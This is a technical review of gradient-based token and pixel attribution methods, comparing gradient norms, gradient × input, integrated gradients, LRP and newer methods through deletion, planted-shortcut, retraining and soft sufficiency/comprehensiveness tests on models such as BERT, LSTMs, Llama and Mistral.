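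Full-gradients need one forward and one backward pass, since the same backward pass produces the derivatives for the biases. With other nonlinear functions, a neuron's output $\sigma(z)$ differs from its slope times its input by $\sigma(z)-\sigma'(z)z$, which counts as an additional bias. Stored averages in batch normalisation also act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that they were often much larger than the explicit ones.

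In the saturation example, the final constant gets 1, the bias inside the ReLU gets 0, and the input gets 0. These scores add up to the output, but they won't satisfy someone who thinks the input deserves the credit. The division among the biases can also be arbitrary. For $x>-10$, the function $\max(0,x+10)-10$ equals $x$, yet its two biases get scores of 10 and −10.

Srinivas and Fleuret introduced bias scores because they had proved that input scores alone can't both satisfy what they call weak dependence and add up to the output. Weak dependence means that the scores depend only on the weights and bias of the current linear piece of a ReLU network, and not on where the input lies within it. Gradient norms have this property, but scores that are constant across a piece can't add up to an output that changes across it.

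Their theorem also covers a looser version of completeness, in which the scores needn't add up as long as some fixed formula recovers $f(x)$ from the scores and the input together. With $D$ inputs, a linear piece has $D$ weights and one bias, but only $D$ scores to represent these $D+1$ numbers. Two different pieces must then have the same scores, and no formula can return the correct output for both throughout the region. (This step assumes that scores vary continuously with the weights. Otherwise, a single score could encode two numbers in its digits.) The theorem doesn't apply to networks without biases, because the gradient and the input are enough to recover their output.

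Integrated gradients give up weak dependence, which can lead to odd results. Let $f=x_1+3x_2$ when neither input exceeds 1, and $f=3x_1+x_2$ when both do. With a baseline of zero, the scores are:

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.5,\,1.5)$ | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| $(2,\,2)$ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| $(4,\,4)$ | 10 | 6 | 16 |

At all three points the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, but the scores rank the inputs in three different ways. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive. It seems less strange if the scores are meant to describe the whole rise from zero, because $x_2$ contributed more during the first part.

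Someone who wants one score per pixel or token still has to combine the bias scores with the input scores. Srinivas and Fleuret do this for image networks, where most biases act at a particular place in the image. Their combined map is a set of input scores, so the theorem applies to it too.

### What each method adds up to

The next table compares the methods and includes occlusion because it measures a contribution directly. Ancona and colleagues point out that an input's occlusion score equals its value times the average derivative of the output with respect to it, as that input alone moves from zero to its current value. The last column gives each method's score for the input of $1-\max(0,1-x)$ at $x=2$, with zero as the baseline where a method needs one.

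| Method | Score of coordinate $i$ | Total | Cost | Saturated input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | $\lvert\partial f/\partial x_i\rvert$ | $\lVert\nabla f\rVert_1$ | One forward and one backward pass | 0 |
| Squared L2 norm | $(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$ | $\lVert\nabla f\rVert_2^2$ | One forward and one backward pass | 0 |
| Gradient × input | $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ | $\nabla f\cdot x$ | One forward and one backward pass | 0 |
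| Integrated gradients | $(x_i-x_i')$ times the average derivative on the path | $f(x)-f(x')$ | One forward and one backward pass per step | 1 |
| LRP, ε-rule | Shares passed back layer by layer | $f(x)$, less what biases and $\epsilon$ absorb | One forward and one modified backward pass | 0 |
| Full-gradients | $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, plus separate scores for biases | $f(x)$ | One forward and one backward pass | 0 |
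| Occlusion | $f(x)$ minus the output with $x_i=0$ | No general total | One forward pass per unit, plus one | 1 |

### Whether scores should add up to the output

Useless scores can easily satisfy conservation. Montavon and colleagues mention a heatmap that gives every pixel an equal share of the output, and another that gives the whole output to the first pixel. Rescaling can also make any set of positive scores add up to $f(x)$ without changing their order or shares. So conservation alone is not a reason to trust a method's ranking.

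*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* points out that conservation gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. By the method's accounting, a token with a score of −2 lowered the output by 2 relative to the baseline, whereas a squared-gradient score of 2 has no such interpretation. This benefit depends on the output being a meaningful quantity, so a difference between two logits is a better candidate than a single logit, which is partly arbitrary.

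Researchers disagree about whether attributions need to satisfy completeness, as the discussion under Apollo Research's post shows. One commenter rejected the requirement, arguing that no sensible method achieves it, and saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. The tentative reply was that scores without some fixed total hardly count as attributions. The commenter has a point when inputs interact, since any division of a product such as $x_1x_2$ between its two inputs is a convention. Apollo Research also gave up conservation when averaging over a dataset. To stop positive and negative scores from cancelling, it took the root mean square of the scores for single inputs, and the results no longer add up to any particular total.

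Whether or not the scores add up, the features with large gradients may not be the ones that matter to the prediction. In *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) accept that gradients measure sensitivity but dispute that sensitivity is the same as importance. Their experiments showed that gradients do not necessarily identify the important features. This finding agrees with the saturation example, which proves mathematically that such failures are possible. It doesn't show how often they happen in language models, which depends on the model, the task and the test of importance.

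## How well gradient norms find the tokens a model uses

Researchers cannot directly observe which tokens a model used, so every test of a saliency score relies on indirect evidence. The simplest test deletes high-scoring words and measures how much the prediction changes. Later experiments planted tokens that the model had to rely on, or removed high-scoring parts of the data and retrained the model. All of these tests try to measure faithfulness, which is how well the scores reflect what the model used rather than what looks plausible to people.

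### Deleting words

In 2016, Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test on their newsgroup classifier, a convolutional network that sorted documents into twenty topics with 80% accuracy. They used the 4,963 test documents with at least 100 tokens. They scored each word by the squared L2 norm of its gradient, computed from the score of the document's true class, and deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero.

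In documents that the network had classified correctly, deleting the words with the highest squared-gradient scores first reduced accuracy much faster than deleting words at random, so squared gradients did find words that mattered. Accuracy fell faster still when the words were ranked by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead.

For misclassified documents, the lowest-scoring words were deleted first, to remove those that counted against the true class and so correct the prediction. This worked with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but deleting the words with the smallest squared gradients had less effect than deleting words at random.

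A year later, Arras and colleagues repeated both tests on film reviews with an LSTM, a recurrent network that uses gates to control which information it keeps. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. LRP again did best in both tests, and squared gradients again did worse than random deletion on misclassified sentences.

An unsigned score was very unlikely to do best in the test on misclassified texts, because the words it ranks lowest are mostly fillers rather than words that oppose the true class. Even random deletion sometimes removes an opposing word. The 2017 paper also lists the words with the highest scores for the class "very positive" across all test sentences. The squared-gradient list includes "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", while the LRP list includes "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous".

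The test on correctly classified texts also favours some methods by design. To first order, setting an embedding $x$ to zero changes the output by $-g\cdot x$, the negative of the gradient × input score. The gradient norm only limits how large this change can be. In the toy network from the first section, zeroing the first token lowers the output from 7 to 5, and zeroing the second lowers it to 2. The gradient × input scores, 2 and 5, match these drops exactly. The squared norms are 25 and 5, so a deletion test that ranks tokens by squared norm would remove the less important token first.

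Zeroing is still a reasonable way to define what matters, and LRP's advantage under that definition is real. But Arras and colleagues were promoting LRP in both papers, first by applying it to text for the first time and then by extending it to LSTMs. A more serious problem is that a document full of zero vectors is unlike anything in the network's training data, so any drop in accuracy may be partly due to the unusual input.

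### Planting shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by building models for which they knew in advance which tokens mattered. They studied shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. BERT sentiment classifiers, for example, learn to largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer would want a saliency method to rank the rating's tokens highest.

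They added two new tokens, #0 and #1, to the vocabulary, and planted them in copies of ordinary training examples according to one of these rules:

- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

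The planted examples made each training set 20% larger. For the rules that need two tokens, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone wouldn't reveal the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test sets where every example contained a shortcut, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same examples, no better than chance, so the rest of the text did not help. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

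Each model had nine tests, one for each combination of a rule and a dataset. The datasets were short film-review sentences (SST2, with about 20 tokens each), full film reviews (IMDB, about ten times longer) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The main measure, precision, is the share of planted tokens found among the top $k$ tokens, where $k$ is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the others. The mean rank is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens.

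The table gives the range of precision across the datasets. Integrated gradients use a mask token as the baseline for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for 3,000 copies of the text, each with random words masked.

| Score | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.29–1.00 | 0.50–0.55 |
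| L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Signed mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the two norms beat every other method on nearly every test, including methods that need hundreds of times more computation. Their lowest precision, 0.87, was for the token-in-context rule on long film reviews. On the LSTM, they found about half of the tokens in all six two-token tests. The mean ranks show that they usually put one planted token at the top of the list and the other much lower. For the ordered pair in long reviews, finding both tokens required going about 50 places down the list.

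The LSTM probably relied on both tokens of the ordered pair, because gradient × input found both most of the time, with precision between 0.81 and 0.92. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each token's vector past every layer, make its gradients less noisy. Saturated gates in the LSTM could also explain the difference between the two models.

L1 and L2 barely differed. The largest gap in precision was 0.08 (0.29 with L1 and 0.37 with L2), for the LSTM on the toxicity data with a single planted token. The planted token's mean rank there was 2 with both norms, so it was usually just below the top. We would expect small gaps if most tokens' gradients have similar shapes and differ mainly in size. Using probabilities instead of logits made no difference to the results for either norm, and in theory it can't, because these models have a single logit and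 switching to the probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same number.

### Why the signed scores failed on BERT

The signed mean did badly on BERT. For a single planted token in SST2, its precision was 0.41 and the token's mean rank was 12. In a 20-token sentence, a token that ranked first 41% of the time and was otherwise spread evenly over the remaining ranks would have a mean rank of about 7. If it ranked last whenever it didn't rank first, its mean rank would be $0.41\cdot1+0.59\cdot20\approx12$, which matches the reported value.

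So the planted token probably had one of the most extreme scores in nearly every sentence, but often with the wrong sign. This agrees with the earlier argument that the sign of a signed sum depends on an arbitrary choice of embedding coordinates. The sign of gradient × input doesn't depend on that choice, but the method shows a similar pattern, with a precision of 0.29 and a mean rank of 17 in the same test. Ranking by absolute value might have improved the results for both methods, though Bastings and colleagues didn't test that.

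Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine BERT tests, so averaging gradients along the path did not help. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped. Changing the baseline from zero to the mask token mattered much more. For the single token in IMDB reviews, it raised precision from 0.59 to 0.99.

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) pooled gradients by signed mean to look for single-token shortcuts in SST2 and found them only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this poor result to the use of signed means.

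All these results come from one training run per model, on English texts with two labels. The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary, so the models learned their embeddings from the planted data alone. This may have made the tokens easier to find than a shortcut made of ordinary words, such as "3 out of 10".

### How sensitivity can find the right tokens

Gradient norms can reach a precision of 0.99 in these tests even if they explain only how fast the output changes and not where its value comes from. Precision and mean rank depend only on the order of the tokens, and sensitivity and contribution should give nearly the same order here. The planted token accounts for almost the whole prediction. Replacing it would also change the prediction most, since swapping #0 for #1 reverses the label and swapping any other word should do very little.

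Gradient norms can identify which inputs a function uses without measuring how much each one contributes. If the function $f=a+b$ from the previous section had two more inputs that it didn't use, both L1 and squared L2 would rank $a$ and $b$ above them, so either score would get 1.00 on a precision test with $k=2$. But both would fail a test of whether the scores match the contributions, because they score $a$ and $b$ equally even when $a=0.9$ and $b=0.5$.

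The planted data leave out the cases in which gradients are most likely to fail. No planted token is evidence against the label, and no text contains two planted tokens that would each be enough to determine the label, as "superb" and "masterpiece" might be in a real review. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gradient norms can find the one or two tokens that decide a BERT classifier's prediction, but little evidence about how well they work on texts in which many words each contribute to the prediction.

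### Retraining after removing pixels

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with unfamiliar inputs by retraining. They scored the pixels of every image in a dataset, replaced the highest-scoring ones with a constant, and trained a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with replaced pixels, a drop in its accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs.

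Images contain a lot of redundant information. On ImageNet, a network trained on images with 90% of their pixels removed at random still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 77% on complete images. Removing the pixels that a good score ranks highest must therefore lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random, and with plain gradients it did not.

Squaring gradients before averaging them over noisy copies of an image helped, while averaging them without squaring did not. Only two kinds of score clearly beat random removal: this squared average and the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies. Squaring first probably helps because it keeps derivatives of opposite sign from cancelling. This is the clearest experimental support for squaring, but it applies only to squaring before an average.

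Retraining also has a weakness, because the new network isn't the one that produced the scores. If an image shows a dog's face and paws, the original network may rely entirely on the face. A network retrained with the face removed can learn to recognise the paws instead, and the test will then count the score as a failure even though it described the original network correctly.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), whom Bastings and colleagues cite, ran a version of this experiment on text. They removed words in several rounds, retrained an LSTM each time, and found that the performance of saliency methods depends on the task.

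### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency on Llama 2

Most recent tests on large language models are again deletion tests. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, use two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class when one removes the top $K$% of tokens:

$$\text{Comp}(K)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[f(X_i)-f(X_i\setminus K)\big].$$

Here $X_i$ is one of $m$ texts, $X_i\setminus K$ is the same text without its top $K$% of tokens, and $f$ is the probability. Sufficiency is the fall in $f$ from keeping only the top $K$% of tokens. A good saliency score gives high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

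Abbasi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, and the older, much smaller BERT and DeBERTa for several tasks. They pooled both gradients and gradient × input with the L1 norm, which makes the gradient × input score a sum of absolute products instead of the usual signed sum. The table shows comprehensiveness for sentiment (SST-2), entailment (MultiNLI) and question answering (QNLI), averaged over all values of $K$. For sentence similarity (STS-B), it shows the correlation between the model's predictions and the correct answers after tokens are removed, so lower is better.

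| Model and score | SST-2 | MultiNLI | QNLI | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, random order | 0.256 | 0.421 | 0.284 | 0.283 |
| Llama 2, gradient L1 norm | 0.216 | 0.364 | 0.334 | 0.351 |
| Llama 2, gradient × input | 0.236 | 0.442 | 0.353 | 0.255 |
| Llama 2, integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.448 | 0.336 | 0.237 |
| Llama 2, NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.519 | 0.363 | 0.233 |
| BERT, random order | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 | 0.457 |
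| BERT, gradient L1 norm | 0.331 | 0.460 | 0.360 | 0.374 |

On Llama 2, the gradient norm did worse than a random order on three of the four tasks. On those three, it also did worse than the L2 norm of a token's embedding, which involves no gradient and is the same wherever the token appears. On BERT and DeBERTa, the gradient norm beat the random order on every task.

NormXLogit, which Abbasi and colleagues developed, multiplies the norm of a token's embedding by the score that the model's final classifier gives to that token's last hidden state. Although they might have favored their own method, they had no obvious reason to make the gradient norm look worse than chance, and they tested all scores for a given model with the same removal procedure. The difference between Llama 2 and the two smaller models is harder to interpret because they deleted tokens from Llama 2's input but replaced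 them with mask tokens for the smaller models, so the type of model and the type of removal changed together.

On BERT, gradient norms find a planted token almost every time, but DecompX finds better words to delete in ordinary film-review sentences. DecompX is designed for BERT-like models and follows each token's contribution through the layers. It scored 0.574 on these sentences, while the gradient norm scored 0.331, which is still well above chance.

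### Order and size

The tests so far give the same results for a token's L2 norm and its squared L2 norm, because precision, mean rank, deletion and comprehensiveness depend only on the order of the tokens, which squaring doesn't change.

Other tests use the sizes of the scores. Soft-NS and Soft-NC, soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, treat each score as a probability. Soft-NS scales the scores to between 0 and 1, then keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its scaled score and sets it to zero otherwise. It measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move, relative to how far they move when every embedding is zero. Soft-NC instead removes each token with a probability equal to its scaled score.

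Suppose three tokens have L2 norms of 3, 2 and 1. If we divide each score by the largest, the probabilities of keeping the tokens are 1, 0.67 and 0.33 under L2, and 1, 0.44 and 0.11 under squared L2. Squaring reduces the expected number of tokens kept from 2 to 1.56. These tests can therefore score the two norms differently, but part of the difference comes from how much text the model still has.

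*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows how badly the number of words kept can distort Soft-NS. On film reviews with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words and gradient saliency kept 21. Random scores got the better Soft-NS, 0.132 compared with 0.087. Since random scores contain no information about the model, their advantage must come from the extra words.

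To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi .$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. The test is repeated for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, and the area under the resulting curve is reported.

When scores are scaled by the largest one, the corrected test can't separate L2 from squared L2 either, because squared scores need half the exponent to reach any target and end up with the same values. For example, to keep 1.56 of the three tokens on average, the scaled L2 scores need $\alpha=2$, which turns them into 1, 0.44 and 0.11. The scaled squared scores already have these values, so they need $\alpha=1$. With other kinds of scaling, such as subtracting the smallest score first, L2 and squared L2 generally still get different results. L1 and L2 can get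 different results even when scores are scaled by the largest one, because a token's L1 norm is not a fixed power of its L2 norm.

### Gradient saliency on Llama 3.1 and Mistral

Huang and Chan ran the corrected test on Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B. Their five datasets covered sentiment, yes/no questions and open-ended writing. They computed gradient saliency with Inseq's default settings, which probably means L2 pooling.

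On the corrected version of Soft-NS, saliency beat random scores in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. On the corrected version of Soft-NC, it did so in only 8 of 15, about what chance would produce. Ordinary deletion and insertion tests covered the three classification datasets. Deletion removes the highest-scoring tokens first and measures how often the prediction flips, so higher is better. Insertion adds the highest-scoring tokens first, and lower is better.

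| Test | Random | Saliency | Gradient × input | Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Soft-NS, Llama 70B (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Corrected Soft-NC, Llama 70B (higher is better) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Deletion, Llama 8B (higher is better) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Deletion, Mistral 7B (higher is better) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Insertion, Llama 8B (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
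| Insertion, Mistral 7B (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Saliency is good at finding tokens that are enough to restore a prediction, but much worse at finding tokens that are necessary for it. On Mistral, it had the best average insertion result of all the methods, by a small margin. Its small advantage in deletion comes entirely from the yes/no questions, each of which comes with a passage that contains the answer. On the two sentiment datasets, it matched random deletion or did slightly worse.

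Redundancy could explain part of this pattern. A film review usually expresses its verdict several times, so a few strong words are enough to reveal it, but removing them leaves others that also express it. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because a method that zeroes one token's value vectors at a time and measures the effect scored 0.26 on deletion for Llama 8B and long reviews, while saliency scored 0.17.

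Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. For each dataset and model, they chose the number of layers that did best on the same kind of test, while the baselines mostly ran with default settings. This tuning gave Grad-ELLM an advantage, which makes its lead of a few hundredths less impressive, but it doesn't affect the comparison between saliency and random scores.

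The favourable results are limited, because Huang and Chan report that attribution methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. They can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top few tokens in the wrong order. The second possibility would be a serious problem for someone who wants to highlight five words in a long prompt.

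Saliency's main advantage is speed. It took 0.63 seconds per film review on Llama 8B, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients and 45 seconds for zeroing tokens one at a time.

### Comparisons that leave out the gradient norm

Some recent papers present a new method as better than gradients without testing a gradient norm. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that combines second derivatives, attention and the effect of masking each token. Its main comparison includes only one plain input-gradient method, integrated gradients. On a test of long-range word associations with Llama 3.1 70B, the paper reports a Soft-NC of 9.9 for HETA and 0.13 for integrated gradients.

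These numbers are hard to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues use the soft tests without controlling how many tokens each method keeps. They also report negative Soft-NC values, which are impossible under Huang and Chan's definition of Soft-NC as a ratio of two distances.

Another test places a sentence containing the answer to a question after an unrelated story, then subtracts the story's share of the total score from the answer sentence's share. Since the shares sum to one, the result should lie between −1 and 1. HETA's reported results range from 4.25 to 5.10, so the calculation must differ from this definition.

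As defined, this test does depend on whether the norms are squared. In the earlier example of one token with an L2 norm of 3 and ten with norms of 1, squaring raised the top token's share from 23% to 47%. If the top token were the answer sentence and the other ten the story, squaring would raise the test result from −0.54 to −0.05.

*DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) compares its method with integrated gradients and a related method, GradientSHAP, but again not with a gradient norm. It counts a token as important if the language model GPT-4.1 ranked it highly when asked which words determined the label. GPT-4.1's rankings agreed fairly well with two human annotators' rankings. But this test measures plausibility, which is whether a score picks the words a reader would consider important, and the classifier may use different ones. If a classifier had learned to rely on a planted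 #0, a faithful score would rank #0 first and do badly on this test.

### Answers with many tokens

When a model writes a long answer, each generated token has its own gradient with respect to all the tokens before it. The usual approach scores the prompt separately for each generated token and adds up the scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that this ignores influence that passes through earlier parts of the answer. If a model works out an intermediate result and then uses it, the last token may depend mainly on that result, with little direct dependence on the prompt words that led to it.

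For each generated token, the CAGE method scores the prompt tokens and the earlier generated tokens, then scales these scores to sum to one. It traces influence back to the prompt by multiplying the scaled scores along each path and adding the products. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled scores, the total influence is $A(I-A)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the model generates $g_1$ and then $g_2$. When it generates $g_1$, the gradient norms are 3 for $p_1$ and 1 for $p_2$. When it generates $g_2$, they are 0 for $p_1$, 1 for $p_2$ and 3 for $g_1$. The only prompt token with a direct influence on $g_2$ is therefore $p_2$, but $p_1$ also influences it indirectly through $g_1$. Three quarters of the score for $g_2$ belongs to $g_1$, and three quarters of that share is attributed to $p_1$. Adding direct and indirect influence gives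 56% for $p_1$ and 44% for $p_2$.

With squared norms, the shares for $g_1$ become 90% and 10%, and 90% of the score for $g_2$ comes from $g_1$. The totals are then 81% for $p_1$ and 19% for $p_2$. Squaring keeps the inputs to each generated token in the same order but increases the largest share at every step, so the choice between L2 and squared L2 matters more as the chain gets longer.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters, using tasks that required several steps of reasoning. They report that it improved several existing scoring methods by up to 40% on average. This is again a test of a method by its own developers, but they compared each score with and without the paths through earlier tokens, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a weak method for comparison. The result also suggests that a gradient norm can do badly on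 a long answer because of how the user combined the scores, even if each generated token's scores were accurate.
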